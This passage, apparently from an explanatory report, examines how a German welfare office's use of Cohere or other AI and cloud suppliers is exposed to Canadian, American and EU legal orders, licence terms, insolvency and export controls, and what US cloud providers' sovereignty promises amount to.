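STACKIT could give the Kassel office an option between running its own servers and sending the application to an American cloud. A foundation owns almost all of the Schwarz Group, STACKIT's parent. STACKIT's data centres are in Germany and Austria, and the group is building a much larger one in Lübbenau, south-east of Berlin, for about €11 billion.

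STACKIT holds the common security certificate ISO 27001 and an attestation under C5, a catalogue of cloud-security criteria from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. For a C5 attestation, an independent auditor examines the provider's controls, such as who may enter the data centre and how staff handle encryption keys. The catalogue also requires providers to disclose where they process data and which legal systems they are subject to. STACKIT's attestation covers its own work, but not the software that Cohere runs on STACKIT or Cohere's support staff.

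Customers very probably don't have to use STACKIT. The April release promises an alternative to depending on any single "vendor or infrastructure stack", and requiring one cloud would contradict this. Cohere also continues to offer Model Vault and self-hosting. In the release, Schwarz Digits describes STACKIT as the "technical backbone" of the venture, which sounds compulsory, but the release says only that the companies will deploy "a sovereign offering" there.

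Investors who also sell computing sometimes want the companies they fund to spend part of the money on their services. The terms of Schwarz's financing of Cohere are secret, but if Cohere has agreed to buy a minimum amount of capacity from STACKIT, Schwarz's cloud provider, it will have a reason to steer German customers there even when another arrangement would suit them better.

The Kassel office would also need to know who runs the model on STACKIT, since "sovereign" could describe two different arrangements. If Schwarz's staff run it, as Amazon's do on its own AI platform, Cohere might never see the application. If Cohere's staff run it on rented machines, the data flow is closer to Model Vault's, but in a German data centre.

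### If the supplier is sold or withdraws

A model's weights are files that keep working after the supplier stops supporting them. For example, Cohere retired the first version of Command R from its hosted service in 2025, but people who had downloaded the weights could still run it. The Kassel office could likewise keep running a copy on its own servers, unless the supplier had built in a licence check or an expiry date. An expiry date would take effect even on air-gapped servers, which the supplier can't shut down remotely.

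The office also needs the legal right to keep using its copy. Suppliers often license business software for a fixed term, after which the customer has to stop using it. In that case, having the weights on its own machines protects the office from a sudden cut-off but not from a refusal to renew.

Cohere released the weights of Command R and Command A under a Creative Commons licence that permits only non-commercial use. Deutscher calls the Command models open-source, but that isn't strictly true of these two, because open-source licences allow use for any purpose. Newer models may come with other terms, so an authority has to check the licence for the exact version it runs.

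Even the non-commercial licence could be useful in an emergency. Neither Cohere nor a new owner could revoke it for users who keep to its terms. A public authority can also argue that its work is non-commercial. In 2014 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne found that the public broadcaster Deutschlandradio had not used a photo commercially by publishing it on its website under a non-commercial licence, although it lost the case on another point. Still, the licence would be an unreliable basis for a welfare system, especially if the office paid an IT company to run the model.

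A sale of Cohere's shares would leave its contracts in force, but the new owner could raise the price or decline to renew when the term ended. If Cohere sold off just one of its products, it would normally need the customer's consent to transfer a German contract to the buyer. The customer could refuse, but might be left with a supplier with no staff left who understood the product.

If the supplier becomes insolvent, a customer may be safer with a Canadian contracting party than with a German one. In Canadian restructurings, customers who meet their obligations can generally keep using licensed intellectual property for the agreed term, even if the company disclaims the contract. In Germany, an insolvency administrator can often choose not to continue a contract that neither side has fully performed, and lawyers have long disputed how far this endangers licences. An authority that wants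 a German contracting party for sovereignty reasons should therefore ask for a licence that would survive insolvency.

When updates stop, the model keeps giving the same answers. The surrounding software is the first problem, because attackers will eventually find security holes that the supplier will no longer fix. The office can reduce this risk by switching to open-source software such as vLLM, which can run several Command models. The model's outdated knowledge causes problems later. If the law on disability benefits changes, for example, the model may summarise an application under the old rules, although staff can partly correct this by including the current law with every request. In the end the graphics chips will fail, and the office will have to find out whether the old model runs on new ones.

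## Which governments can give the company orders

A copy of the model and a good licence protect the Kassel welfare office from its supplier's business decisions, but not from a government that orders the supplier to hand over a file or stop a delivery.

A contract cannot exempt a company from a valid legal order, because it binds only the parties that sign it. If Cohere promised the office never to give data to foreign police, and a judge in Toronto then ordered it to do so, its managers would have to break either the contract or the law. Most managers would break the contract. The office could sue for damages, though courts often refuse to enforce a promise to disobey the law. The office might not find out about the disclosure, because Canadian and American judges can forbid a provider to tell its customers about an order.

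A supplier can still promise to check every order, contest the doubtful ones and notify the customer when the law allows it. It can also set up the service so that it has no readable data to hand over, which protects the customer much better.

### Canada and the OVHcloud case

Canada has the most direct power over the combined company, whose parent is a Canadian corporation run from Toronto. Under the Criminal Code, a judge can issue a production order if the police have reasonable grounds to believe that someone has committed an offence and that a company has evidence of it in its "possession or control". The data need not be in Canada. McMillan's *Quebec Superior Court Orders That Corporations Must Provide Information to Police* describes how the court ordered the company behind Snapchat to produce information it kept in California.

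A case against OVHcloud, a French cloud company that advertises European data sovereignty, shows that Canadian courts may demand data stored in other countries. According to Techzine's *Canadian court may threaten European sovereignty*, in April 2024 Canada's federal police demanded subscriber and account data linked to four IP addresses. They did not ask for the content of any communications. The servers were in France, the UK and Australia.

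OVHcloud's French parent objected that it did not operate in Canada and that a French blocking statute barred it from handing over the data. The Canadian subsidiary had no technical access to the parent's data, according to court documents cited in heise online's *Canadian Court*. France offered to speed up a request under its legal-assistance treaty with Canada, the traditional way to get evidence from another country.

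On 25 September 2025 the Ontario Court of Justice nevertheless upheld the order against both companies. *What digital sovereignty?* (2025), a critique by a Canadian privacy lawyer, gives the judge's main reasons:

- The subsidiary had enough control over the data, partly because it had helped the police with a foreign IP address before.
- The parent had a "virtual presence" in Canada, based on the group's data centres there and a website that presents OVHcloud as one global business.
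- The French statute applied, but France rarely enforces it, so the company ran no real risk of prosecution.
- The police may choose between the treaty and a production order.

OVHcloud applied for judicial review. OVHcloud (2026) confirmed on 31 July that Canadian authorities had since charged both companies with failing to comply with the order and with obstructing justice. OVHcloud intends to contest the charges, and no verdict is public as of early December. The charges suggest that no court has set the order aside. The maximum fine for ignoring a production order is C$250,000, but there is no limit on the fine for a company convicted of obstruction.

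Cohere would be in a weaker position than OVHcloud because its parent is in Toronto. The lawyer mainly objects that a Canadian court has no power over a French parent with no offices in Canada, but he accepts that a company within a court's jurisdiction generally has to produce records it controls, wherever they are.

For Aleph Alpha's customers, the question is whether Cohere, in Toronto, controls data held in Heidelberg. A 2025 Quebec ruling on TD Bank, which the critique also discusses, is closer to Cohere's situation than the OVHcloud case. The court found that the Canadian bank had enough control over a foreign subsidiary that it had to produce the subsidiary's records. As sole shareholder after the merger, Cohere could give Aleph Alpha's managing directors binding instructions, and a Canadian judge could treat that power as control.

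Aleph Alpha's managing directors in Heidelberg may refuse an instruction to break the law, and they could cite EU data protection law. But the merger exposes the company's customers to a legal risk they did not face under its previous owners. The risk is small for customers who run the software themselves, because Aleph Alpha has little of their data to hand over.

### Canada's lawful-access bill

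A production order covers data that a provider already has. Bill C-22 would also let the Canadian government require providers to build the means to retrieve data for the police and the intelligence service. The bill is not yet law. The Senate passed it on 3 December 2026 by 58 votes to 6, with amendments that the House of Commons still has to consider (Geist, 2026, *I Obviously Believe It Can*).

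The Government of Canada's *Backgrounder* (2026), which describes the bill as first introduced, sets out two ways to impose these duties. The cabinet can designate classes of "core providers", probably starting with telecommunications and satellite companies, and regulate what they must be able to do. The public safety minister can also order an individual provider, core or not, to develop a particular capability. Such an order may be secret, but the Intelligence Commissioner, an independent overseer, has to approve it.

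Cohere is unlikely to be among the first core providers, but a ministerial order could plausibly cover its hosted services. In *Chasing Surveillance Powers, Canada Risks the CLOUD Act Deal It Needs*, Salgado (2026) criticises the bill's definition of an electronic service provider as vague and notes that it includes foreign companies with customers in Canada.

The bill would affect three kinds of data that Cohere may hold:

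| Data | What the bill would change | What it could reveal about the Kassel office |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriber information | A judge could order it on a low threshold of suspicion | Which office or employee has an account |
| Metadata | Regulations could require core providers to keep it for up to a year | When the office used the service |
| Content | The retention rules exclude it, but a provider may have to build a way to retrieve it | Possibly the application itself |

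The subscriber order would apply to anyone who provides services to the public. In *Three Fixes for Lawful Access*, Geist (2026) told a Senate committee that Justice officials had confirmed this could include a daycare. The order would therefore almost certainly apply to Cohere.

The rules on encryption matter most for Cohere's encrypted Model Vault, where the company cannot read customers' text. The House of Commons added limits on orders that would create a "systemic vulnerability" or require decryption. But the amended definition excludes risks that affect only people named in a warrant, and Geist argues that this exclusion would still let the government demand built-in access. On the last day of debate, the Senate voted 49 to 13 against an amendment that would have barred orders to decrypt data or weaken its protection. Senator Tony Dean, who supports the bill, said it did not affect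 end-to-end encryption.

Cohere's control over updates could become a weakness, because a government that wanted one customer's text might order the company to send that customer a special version. The bill's safeguards may well forbid this, but no court has interpreted them. An office that checks each new version itself might notice the change, whether or not the law allowed it.

### A data-access deal between Canada and the United States

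Canada and the United States have been negotiating since 2022 over an agreement that would let each country's investigators send orders directly to providers in the other. They had not reached one by mid-August 2026, according to Salgado. US authorities can already send orders to companies within US jurisdiction without one, because the CLOUD Act's rules on US orders are separate from the part that authorises such agreements.

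Under existing agreements, an order must concern a serious crime and identify a specific account or person. It cannot require a provider to decrypt data, and it cannot target the other country's people or anyone located there. Under a similar agreement with Canada, American investigators could not target a Canadian through Cohere, but they might be able to target a German in Germany. Only the agreement's final terms or EU law could prevent this.

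UK authorities had sent 20,142 such orders to American providers by October 2024. BSIA (2026), a report from Canada's Balsillie School of International Affairs, cites this figure as evidence of mass surveillance and urges Canada to suspend the talks. But Cohere, as a Canadian company, would receive orders from the United States, which has used its agreement with Britain far less than Britain has.

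Critics of Bill C-22 disagree about whether it helps or harms the talks. Salgado thinks American anger at its surveillance powers could prevent an agreement, while Kate Robertson, quoted in Citizen Lab's *Trump Wants to Tap Your Phone. Ottawa Might Let Him* (2026), says the bill would "move the ball up the field". Both could be right about different parts of the bill. According to the summary of *Bill C-22, An Act respecting lawful access* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), Canada could enforce foreign orders for subscriber and transmission data, which would make cooperation easier even if other parts annoyed Congress.

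### Germany and the European Union

German prosecutors can obtain court orders against Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, and the planned Berlin headquarters will give them another address for serving orders on Cohere. Germany's data-protection authorities can also order a company to stop sending personal data abroad. Since August 2026, EU rules on electronic evidence have let prosecutors in one member state send production orders directly to a provider's representative in another, normally due within ten days. These orders can apply to foreign providers and to data held outside the EU.

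Those rules may not cover Cohere's AI services. They apply to a company that stores or processes data for its users only if storage is a defining part of the service. A cloud drive clearly qualifies, but a model that summarises text and deletes it after 30 days might not. For data held for a public authority, only the country where the authority is located can issue such an order, so French prosecutors could not use one to obtain the Kassel office's data.

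EU law also restricts how a company may respond to a foreign government's request for data. Under the GDPR, a provider may process personal data for a customer only on that customer's instructions, unless EU or member-state law requires otherwise. A Canadian or American order does not meet that exception. Under Article 48, EU countries recognise a foreign court's order to hand over personal data only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a legal-assistance treaty. Without such an agreement, the transfer may still be lawful if another GDPR rule permits it.

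A foreign court can still issue an order despite these rules, but if the company complies by transferring data unlawfully, it can be fined up to €20 million, or 4% of worldwide annual revenue if that is higher. Based on the US$240 million of recurring revenue that Cohere reportedly reached in 2025, the €20 million maximum would apply. That is far more than Canada's maximum fine for ignoring a production order, but a company that sells to the Canadian government might fear a criminal conviction more than either fine.

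Canadian courts sometimes give weight to European law. Fasken's *International Comity Prevails* (2024) describes a case in which an Ontario appeal court let BMW black out personal data in documents for a civil lawsuit because of the GDPR. The data were irrelevant to the dispute, so withholding them did little to hinder the lawsuit. A criminal investigation that depends on the data would be a harder case. Still, Cohere could argue that regulators enforce the GDPR much more seriously than France enforces its blocking statute. In 2023, for example, Ireland fined Meta €1.2 billion for transferring data to the United States.

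### What the EU's decision on Canada covers

The European Commission's adequacy decision on Canada lets organisations send personal data, without extra contractual safeguards, to recipients that are subject to Canada's federal privacy law for private businesses. These include Cohere when it processes customers' data commercially, but not Canadian public bodies. The Kassel office may therefore send an application to Cohere in Toronto, but the decision gives the office no basis for sending it to the Canadian police.

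Data sent to Canada under the decision are also subject to Canadian law. Canada's private-sector privacy law allows a company to disclose personal information without consent when a court order requires it. The Commission considered such rules when it reviewed the decision and kept it in force in January 2024.

Bill C-22 could give opponents of the decision a new argument. The EU Court of Justice has struck down two arrangements for transferring data to the United States because of American surveillance, and it has repeatedly rejected laws that required telecommunications companies to keep everyone's metadata. A Canadian rule to keep metadata for a year would be open to a similar challenge. But the Court would have to examine Canadian law as a whole, and the decision stays valid unless the Commission or the Court ends it.

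If Canada lost its adequacy decision, companies could still transfer data to Toronto under standard contracts approved by the Commission. The loss would affect a welfare office much more, because German social law allows its data to be processed in a country like Canada only if that country has an adequacy decision.

Canadian surveillance law could also affect which public contracts Cohere can win. The proposed EU Cloud and AI Development Act would set four assurance levels for cloud services (Geist 2026, *What If the U.S. Demanded This?*). Providers controlled by a non-EU country could not reach the third level, which is meant to suit EU classified information, unless the Commission designated that country an "associated third country".

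To qualify, Canada would need an adequacy decision, and it could not have powers over providers that conflict with EU limits on foreign access to data or force them to degrade their services in ways EU law doesn't recognise. A leaked draft statement for the October summit between Canada and the EU showed that both sides wanted Canada to obtain this status. The OVHcloud prosecution makes Canada a less convincing candidate because a Canadian court ordered the European provider to produce data in conflict with French law.

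### The CLOUD Act's two tests

The CLOUD Act grew out of a dispute over a Microsoft customer's emails stored in Ireland. An American appeals court ruled in 2016 that a US warrant did not apply to them, and Congress passed the act in 2018, before the Supreme Court decided the case. The act covers companies that provide communications, storage or data-processing services to the public. This probably includes Cohere, because of its hosted service.

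The act applies to Cohere only if the company is subject to US jurisdiction and has the data in its "possession, custody, or control".

Personal jurisdiction depends on the company's links with the United States. American courts have general power over a company that is "at home" there, usually because it has its headquarters or legal seat in the country. Cohere has neither there, so an order against it would normally have to relate to its American activities. It has offices in San Francisco and New York, serves American customers and uses Google's infrastructure in the United States for its hosted service. It has also had to defend a copyright lawsuit that news publishers filed in a federal court in New York in 2025.

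These links would very probably be enough to support an order about a file in the hosted service. They would be less convincing if Aleph Alpha's staff ran a model in Germany and nobody in the United States was involved.

Under the "possession, custody, or control" test, a company controls data if it has a legal right to obtain them, and some American courts also accept the practical ability to do so. Cohere controls text in its own logs. It also controls a readable file on a rented server in Frankfurt if its engineers can open it from Toronto.

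Both tests predate the CLOUD Act, and US courts have applied them to a Canadian company. In the early 1980s, a US grand jury served the Bank of Nova Scotia's Miami office with a subpoena for records at its Caribbean branches. Although local secrecy laws impeded disclosure, a court fined the bank US$25,000 a day, for a total of US$1.825 million. Control was easy to prove because the branches and the Miami office belonged to the same legal entity. With separate companies, a court would look more closely at which records one could obtain from the other.

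A provider can ask an American court to narrow or cancel an order that conflicts with foreign law. The CLOUD Act has a procedure for this, but only when the foreign country has a data-access agreement with the United States. Canada has none yet, and Germany appears to have none either. Cohere would have to rely on older case law, under which the judge weighs the interests of both countries.

Private lawsuits can also affect how long a company keeps data. In May 2025 a judge in the New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, and the general duty lasted until September. A similar order could override Cohere's 30-day deletion. The order against OpenAI exempted business customers whose text the company did not retain, so the Kassel office has a good reason to ask Cohere not to log anything.

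### An American shareholder is not an American parent

The combined company's links to the United States expose it to different degrees. The last row is hypothetical.

| American link | Is it within US jurisdiction? | Which customer data could it have to produce? |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere's US offices | Yes, and they link the rest of the company to the US | Data that Cohere controls |
| Engineers in the US | Yes | They strengthen the case for control if they can open customers' files |
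| A separate US subsidiary | Yes | Its own data, and perhaps data it can routinely get from Toronto |
| Google as a subcontractor | Yes | Data on its machines that it can read |
| Nvidia as a minority shareholder | Yes | None, unless it also provides a service that handles the data |
| An American parent company | Yes | Probably everything that Cohere controls |

A minority shareholder like Nvidia can ask for financial reports but has no right to see a welfare office's prompts, so a government could not get those prompts by ordering Nvidia to hand them over. The same would be true if American investors together held most of the shares, as long as none of them could direct the company.

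An American parent could appoint Cohere's board, demand information from its managers and, through Cohere, instruct Aleph Alpha's managing directors. US authorities could then serve an order on the parent and argue that it controlled the data. Closing Cohere's offices in San Francisco and New York would no longer do much to protect the data from US orders.

A German veto over a sale to an American buyer would therefore provide some protection, but mainly for data in the German business, because Cohere already has enough American links for US authorities to reach its hosted service.

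### Export controls and American chips

Export controls can interrupt a customer's supply of AI models without anyone accessing its data. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used them to force the American AI company Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice, although the executive order on model testing disclaims any licensing requirement.

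American export law covers software and technology that are in the United States or come from there, as well as some foreign products made with American technology. Anthropic is an American company, so the department could act against it directly. Its power over Cohere would depend on where Cohere had developed and stored the model, and on how much of the model's technology counted as American under the rules.

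A comparable order could stop Cohere's American staff from supplying or supporting a model. It could also bar Google, Amazon or Microsoft from offering the model to foreign customers and block the export of weights stored in the United States. Customers of the hosted service could face a sudden outage, because Cohere would have to move to other infrastructure.

The order could not remove a model that already runs on a customer's own server. It would also have much less legal force over a model that Cohere had developed and stored in Canada and supplied to Germany through employees in Toronto. The United States might claim authority over that model because of the chips used to train it. Even without such a claim, it could threaten to cut off Cohere's access to chips.

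Cohere would find it hard to resist that threat. Nvidia dominates the market for the chips that train large models, and the main alternatives, from AMD and Google, are also American. Nvidia owns shares in Cohere but would still have to obey American export law. Cohere has pledged to commit at least C$1.7 billion to computing in Canada, which will probably pay for a large number of American chips. The US government will have a say over replacements for those chips, even though the data centres will be Canadian.

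Chips a customer has already installed would keep working under a ban. The Kassel office would be affected when it needed spare parts or more capacity, or when Nvidia stopped providing software updates. Cohere would be affected sooner, because training a competitive new model takes thousands of chips. An authority with its own server could therefore keep using its current model but might wait a long time for a better one.

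A general US ban on chip exports to Canada or Germany seems unlikely. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have restricted exports of advanced chips and the weights of some models to most of the world, but it largely exempted close allies, including both countries. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025. Both administrations kept the option of changing their policies, however, and the Anthropic order shows how quickly the Commerce Department can act against a particular product.

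Canada and the EU, like the United States, have powers over supply. Canada could use its export-control law to require permits for advanced AI technology. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, and in serious cases it can order them to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. German customers could lose access to a Cohere model through such an order.

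### One file, three authorities

In a hypothetical case, the disability-benefit application from Kassel becomes evidence in an international fraud investigation. An American, a Canadian and a German authority each want the application and the model's summary, and each has grounds for an order under its own law.

In the hosted version, a clerk sent the application to Cohere ten days ago with logging on. A readable copy is on Google's servers in the United States. In the air-gapped version, the application is only on the office's machines, and nobody has sent a copy to Cohere's support staff.

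| Authority | Hosted service | Air-gapped server |
|---|---|---|
| American | Warrant to Cohere, or to Google if it can read the file | Request to Germany under a legal-assistance treaty |
| Canadian | Production order to Cohere in Toronto | Request to Germany under a legal-assistance treaty |
| German | Court order to the welfare office, or an order or treaty request for Cohere's copy | Court order to the welfare office |

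The American prosecutor first tells Cohere to preserve the file, which would otherwise be deleted after 30 days. A judge then issues a warrant. Cohere does business in the United States and can open its own logs, so the order passes both tests. Cohere can object that the GDPR forbids disclosure, but the objection is weak because the file is already in the United States. The judge may also order Cohere not to tell the office.

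The Canadian police have an even simpler case on jurisdiction, because they can serve their order at Cohere's headquarters. But the logs are on American servers, and US law restricts providers from giving the content of communications directly to foreign governments. Cohere's lawyers would have to decide whether this restriction applies to a Canadian company's logs. If it does, the police may need to ask the United States for help, which Salgado says takes roughly three to six months.

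The German prosecutor can request the original record directly from the welfare office. Benefit records are confidential even within the German state, so a judge has to approve their release, and full disclosure generally requires a serious offence. The prosecutor would want Cohere's copy mainly if the clerk were a suspect and might destroy the original. An order under the EU's rules on electronic evidence would be the fastest way to get it, if those rules cover Cohere. The alternative would be a treaty request to Canada.

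If the file is on the air-gapped server, the German prosecutor still goes through the office to get it. The American and Canadian authorities can still serve orders on Cohere, but Cohere can truthfully answer that it has no copy and no way to get one. Those authorities then have to ask Germany for help. German authorities check the request against German law, and a German judge decides whether the office must release the file.

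A foreign government could try to get around this by ordering Cohere to hide a copying function in its next update. The function could collect the application but not send it anywhere, so someone would have to carry the copy out of the building and risk prosecution in Germany.

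## What US cloud providers promise

A public authority can buy an air-gapped server from Microsoft or Google as well as from Cohere. Since 2025, Microsoft, Google and Amazon have added services for European customers who worry about US government orders. The companies' French managers defended these services under oath on 13 May 2026, before a parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependence. The transcript is in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026). Philippe Latombe, who chaired the inquiry, put the three companies' combined share of the European cloud market at 70%.

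Microsoft, Amazon and Google own and run most of their European services. Microsoft and Google also sell systems that customers run in their own buildings, and they license technology to European companies that use it to run separate clouds. In the table, "probably" marks an inference.

| Service | Who owns the operator | Who holds the keys | Who installs updates | If cut off from the US | Is the promise in contracts? |
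|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's public cloud in Europe | Microsoft | Microsoft, unless the customer chooses to | Microsoft | Microsoft would sue, and some customers could move to Delos Cloud | The promise to sue is, for listed governments |
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Amazon | Amazon, unless the customer chooses otherwise | Amazon's staff in the EU | Amazon says it would keep running | Twelve months' notice of closure |
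| Google Cloud with regional controls | Google | Google, unless the customer chooses otherwise | Google | Google would give customers access to its code | Unclear |
| Azure Local, disconnected | The customer runs it | The customer | The customer | Keeps running | Depends on the licence |
| Google's air-gapped cloud | The customer or a contractor runs it | Probably the customer | Probably whoever runs it | Keeps running | Depends on the licence |
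| Bleu (France) | Orange and Capgemini | Probably Bleu or the customer | Probably Bleu, with software from Microsoft | Keeps running, but without new software | The customer's contract is with Bleu |
| Delos Cloud (Germany) | SAP | Probably Delos or the customer | Probably Delos, with software from Microsoft | Keeps running, but without new software | The customer's contract is with Delos |
| S3NS (France) | Thales, with 5% held by Google | Probably S3NS or the customer | S3NS, with software from Google | Thales promises twelve months | The customer's contract is with S3NS |

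### Microsoft's pledge to go to court

In April 2025 Microsoft announced five "digital commitments" to Europe. The most important for sovereignty are its promises to contest in court any government order to stop serving European customers, to keep copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it loses, and to have a board of European nationals oversee its European data centres.

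The board is the weakest of these. According to an executive overview by Microsoft, its members took office in June 2025 and work for Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited, which owns Microsoft's data-centre companies in Europe. They have to obey European law, as Microsoft's Irish managers always did. But Microsoft owns their employer and can presumably replace them, so their nationality doesn't make them independent.

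The promise to sue has more legal force. In September 2025 Microsoft added it to its standard data-protection terms, as Appendix D. It binds Microsoft Corporation and all its subsidiaries, and customers don't have to ask for it. A web page by Microsoft lists who benefits:

- national, federal and regional governments in the EU, in countries joining the EU and in the European Free Trade Association
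- the same levels of government in the UK, Monaco and the Vatican
- the European Commission

The list does not include local government, so if the city of Kassel runs the welfare office, its lawyers should check whether the clause covers it. Private companies are not listed either, although Microsoft France's president, Corine de Bilbao, told the Assemblée nationale that Microsoft had also made contractual commitments to operators of critical services.

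Appendix D obliges Microsoft to challenge an American order in court, but Microsoft could lose, and the published summaries include no promise that the service will continue during the lawsuit. Such an order can take effect immediately. The order against Anthropic in June 2026 lasted almost three weeks, and few lawsuits end that quickly.

If Microsoft lost, its customers would depend on the fallback arrangements. A partnership with Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of the German software company SAP, would let public bodies and highly regulated companies move to a European-run system, but only if a non-European government had legally restricted Microsoft and Microsoft had stopped the service as a result. Moving many authorities at once would require a lot of spare capacity, and Microsoft has not said how much Delos has.

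European partners would have the legal right to use the code Microsoft stores in Switzerland, but they would also need engineers who understood it. US export law may still apply to American software stored abroad, so the US government might be able to ban the partners from using the code even with Microsoft's permission. A European partner with no American business could probably ignore such a ban, but SAP could not, because it earns a large part of its revenue in the United States.

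A year after the announcement, Microsoft's progress report *One year on* (Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel, 2026) stated that the board, the contract clause and the Delos partnership were in place. Microsoft had also promised in 2025 to hire an independent auditor to verify its commitments. The report cites a favourable ranking by the market researcher Forrester, but no independent audit.

### Who can open a file in Microsoft's cloud

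In February 2025, Microsoft finished its "EU Data Boundary", a data-residency promise to store and process European customers' data in the EU and the European Free Trade Association. The promise now also covers support data and AI tools such as Copilot, but it does not stop an engineer in Seattle from logging in to a European server.

Microsoft's Data Guardian is meant to address that gap. In the 2025 version, Microsoft's own employees in Europe were to approve and monitor every remote login by its engineers. *Microsoft adds EU access oversight and offline AI to its sovereign cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a "trusted European partner" will now oversee the logins, and that a second tool will keep records that nobody can change unnoticed. An outside partner is an improvement because Microsoft can't give it instructions the way it can an employee. But the descriptions don't cover software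 updates, which Microsoft still writes and installs in its public cloud.

Since October 2026, customers have also been able to keep the master encryption key on their own hardware. If the Kassel office withdrew its key, Microsoft could no longer read the stored benefit application. To protect the application while a model summarises it, the office would also need confidential computing, Microsoft's version of the sealed-off hardware in Cohere's encrypted Model Vault.

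These protections help only customers who turn them on. By default, Microsoft manages the keys. Philippe Limantour, Microsoft France's technology director, said he did not know what percentage of customers used the stronger options.

Microsoft also promises to challenge any government's demand for the data of European companies and public bodies where it has a legal basis, and to pay compensation if it discloses data in breach of the GDPR. *The Empty Promise Microsoft Made to EU Customers*, on the personal blog flyingpenguin, argues that Microsoft's promise to sue misses the main danger because it covers orders to shut down a service but not orders to hand over data. That is true of Appendix D, but the article does not take into account the separate promise to challenge data demands. Its point that Microsoft does hand over data stored abroad is better supported, and it cites 115 US warrants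 in six months for content outside the United States. The figure does not show how many of these concerned European organisations. De Bilbao said Microsoft had disclosed no data from European public administrations, and data from one private company in three years.

### Microsoft's promises to Canada

Microsoft made similar promises to Canada in December 2025, when it announced more than C$7.5 billion of spending there over two years. It said it would process more Canadian data in Canada and offer Cohere's models on its AI platform. It also said it would use legal and diplomatic means, including lawsuits, to fight an attempt to cut off Canadian customers.

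The Canadian government is not a beneficiary of Appendix D, so it would need its own clause to enforce Microsoft's promise in court. The plan also shows that Cohere and the American providers are not simply rivals, since a Canadian ministry that uses a Cohere model through Microsoft depends mainly on Microsoft's promises.

### Amazon's German companies

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, opened a separate cloud for Europe in January 2026, with its first data centres in Brandenburg. The cloud has a new parent company and three subsidiaries, all incorporated in Germany, according to Amazon's *AWS launches AWS European Sovereign Cloud and announces expansion across Europe*. EU citizens run these companies. One subsidiary employs the operating staff, according to AWS's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

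The separation goes further than in Microsoft's public cloud. Under the plan in Amazon's *Built, operated, controlled, and secured in Europe*, the German companies own the infrastructure and hold the root certificates, the digital credentials that machines use to recognise one another. Without their own certificates, the companies would depend on Amazon's other systems whenever two servers connected. All operating staff are based in the EU, and Amazon intends to move gradually to employing only EU citizens, according to Help Net Security's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud puts data, operations, and oversight inside the EU*.

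Amazon says this cloud could keep running if Europe lost its connection to the rest of the world. Julien Lépine, who represents AWS in France, told the Assemblée nationale that the European engineers have all the source code and can install and maintain it themselves. He also said that the company's articles of association provide for this. Outsiders can check this in the articles, which are public for German companies.

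But Amazon ultimately owns the German companies, so it could change their articles. As with Cohere and Aleph Alpha, it can also give their managing directors binding instructions. The directors could perhaps cite EU law to refuse an American order to disclose personal data, but they probably couldn't cite it to refuse an instruction to close the service in an orderly way.

Amazon has set up an advisory board for its European cloud and says the board is legally obliged to act in that cloud's best interest. Three of the board's five members are Amazon employees. One of them, according to AWS's governance page, leads a team that talks to policymakers about using more cloud computing. The board is advisory, which suggests that it has no veto.

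Arnaud David, AWS's head of public policy for France and the EU, said that contracts also require twelve months' notice before Amazon closes any part of the service. That gives an authority time to switch providers if Amazon loses interest in the business. An American sanctions order would take effect sooner, and Amazon would have to break either its contracts or US law. David cited a Dutch justice ministry study that called an interruption improbable. Latombe asked whether the contracts allowed for nationalising the company in such a case, and requested a written answer.

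AWS encrypts all data and manages the keys by default, but customers can store the keys with a European company such as Thales. AWS also relies on Nitro, a hardware system designed to prevent AWS staff from accessing customers' data on its servers.

### Google's own cloud

Google adds controls to its ordinary cloud instead of running a separate one for Europe. Customers can choose the region where Google stores and processes their data, and can keep their encryption keys outside Google's systems. They can then require Google to give a reason each time it needs a key, and can refuse the request. The infrastructure and updates remain Google's.

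Google promises that if it had to interrupt its services, it would give customers access to its code so that they could continue on their own, an arrangement similar to Microsoft's Swiss repository. Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes, Google Cloud's head of public affairs in France, admitted to the inquiry that this would not be simple and that customers would need engineers to do it. A welfare office does not have such engineers. He called the promise a commitment but did not say whether it was in customers' contracts.

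### Systems that customers run themselves

Azure Local is a version of Microsoft's cloud that runs in the customer's own data centre, on hardware the customer buys from resellers. In November 2026 Microsoft made Foundry Local, its software for running AI models on Azure Local, generally available (Microsoft, 2026). Foundry Local works without any outside connection, so the Kassel office could run a model in its own building to summarise benefit applications, much as it could with Cohere's software.

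Tools for building AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps) are still in preview for fully disconnected systems, as is the option to disconnect an existing system from Microsoft without reinstalling it. With that option, an authority could use the connected version in normal times and disconnect only in a crisis. The status of Microsoft 365 Local, the company's office software, is unclear. Microsoft (2025) listed it as generally available in November 2025, but Stanciuc described it eleven months later as a preview for approved customers.

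Google's air-gapped cloud has sold well to defence and financial customers, according to Geraud de Lescazes, who said that a system with no connection cannot be disconnected. BWI, the German armed forces' IT company, chose it in 2025. American software can evidently be used for German military data if the provider cannot reach the machines.

These systems give the American companies as little access to customers' data as Cohere's air-gapped version gives Cohere. They also share its weakness of needing security updates from abroad. Asked what happens when updates stop, Limantour said that systems keep running and that the risks would take "semesters", or half-years, to become serious. The inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, had just cited an estimate by France's cybersecurity agency that attackers exploit an unpatched flaw within five days on average. An air gap keeps most of those attackers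 out, so Limantour's figure may be realistic for a sealed system, but it is far too optimistic for one with an internet connection.

### Clouds that European companies run

Bleu, S3NS and Delos Cloud run American software, but none belongs to an American company. France has encouraged this model through SecNumCloud, its cybersecurity agency's security qualification for cloud services, which requires protection from non-European law. Google accepts that it can't qualify itself because, as Geraud de Lescazes said, it is American "by nationality and capital".

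S3NS is the most advanced of the three. The French defence company Thales controls it, while Google owns 5% and has a board observer with no vote or veto. In December 2025 S3NS obtained a three-year SecNumCloud qualification for about thirty services, which cover infrastructure and development platforms but not finished applications such as email.

Updates reach S3NS in stages:

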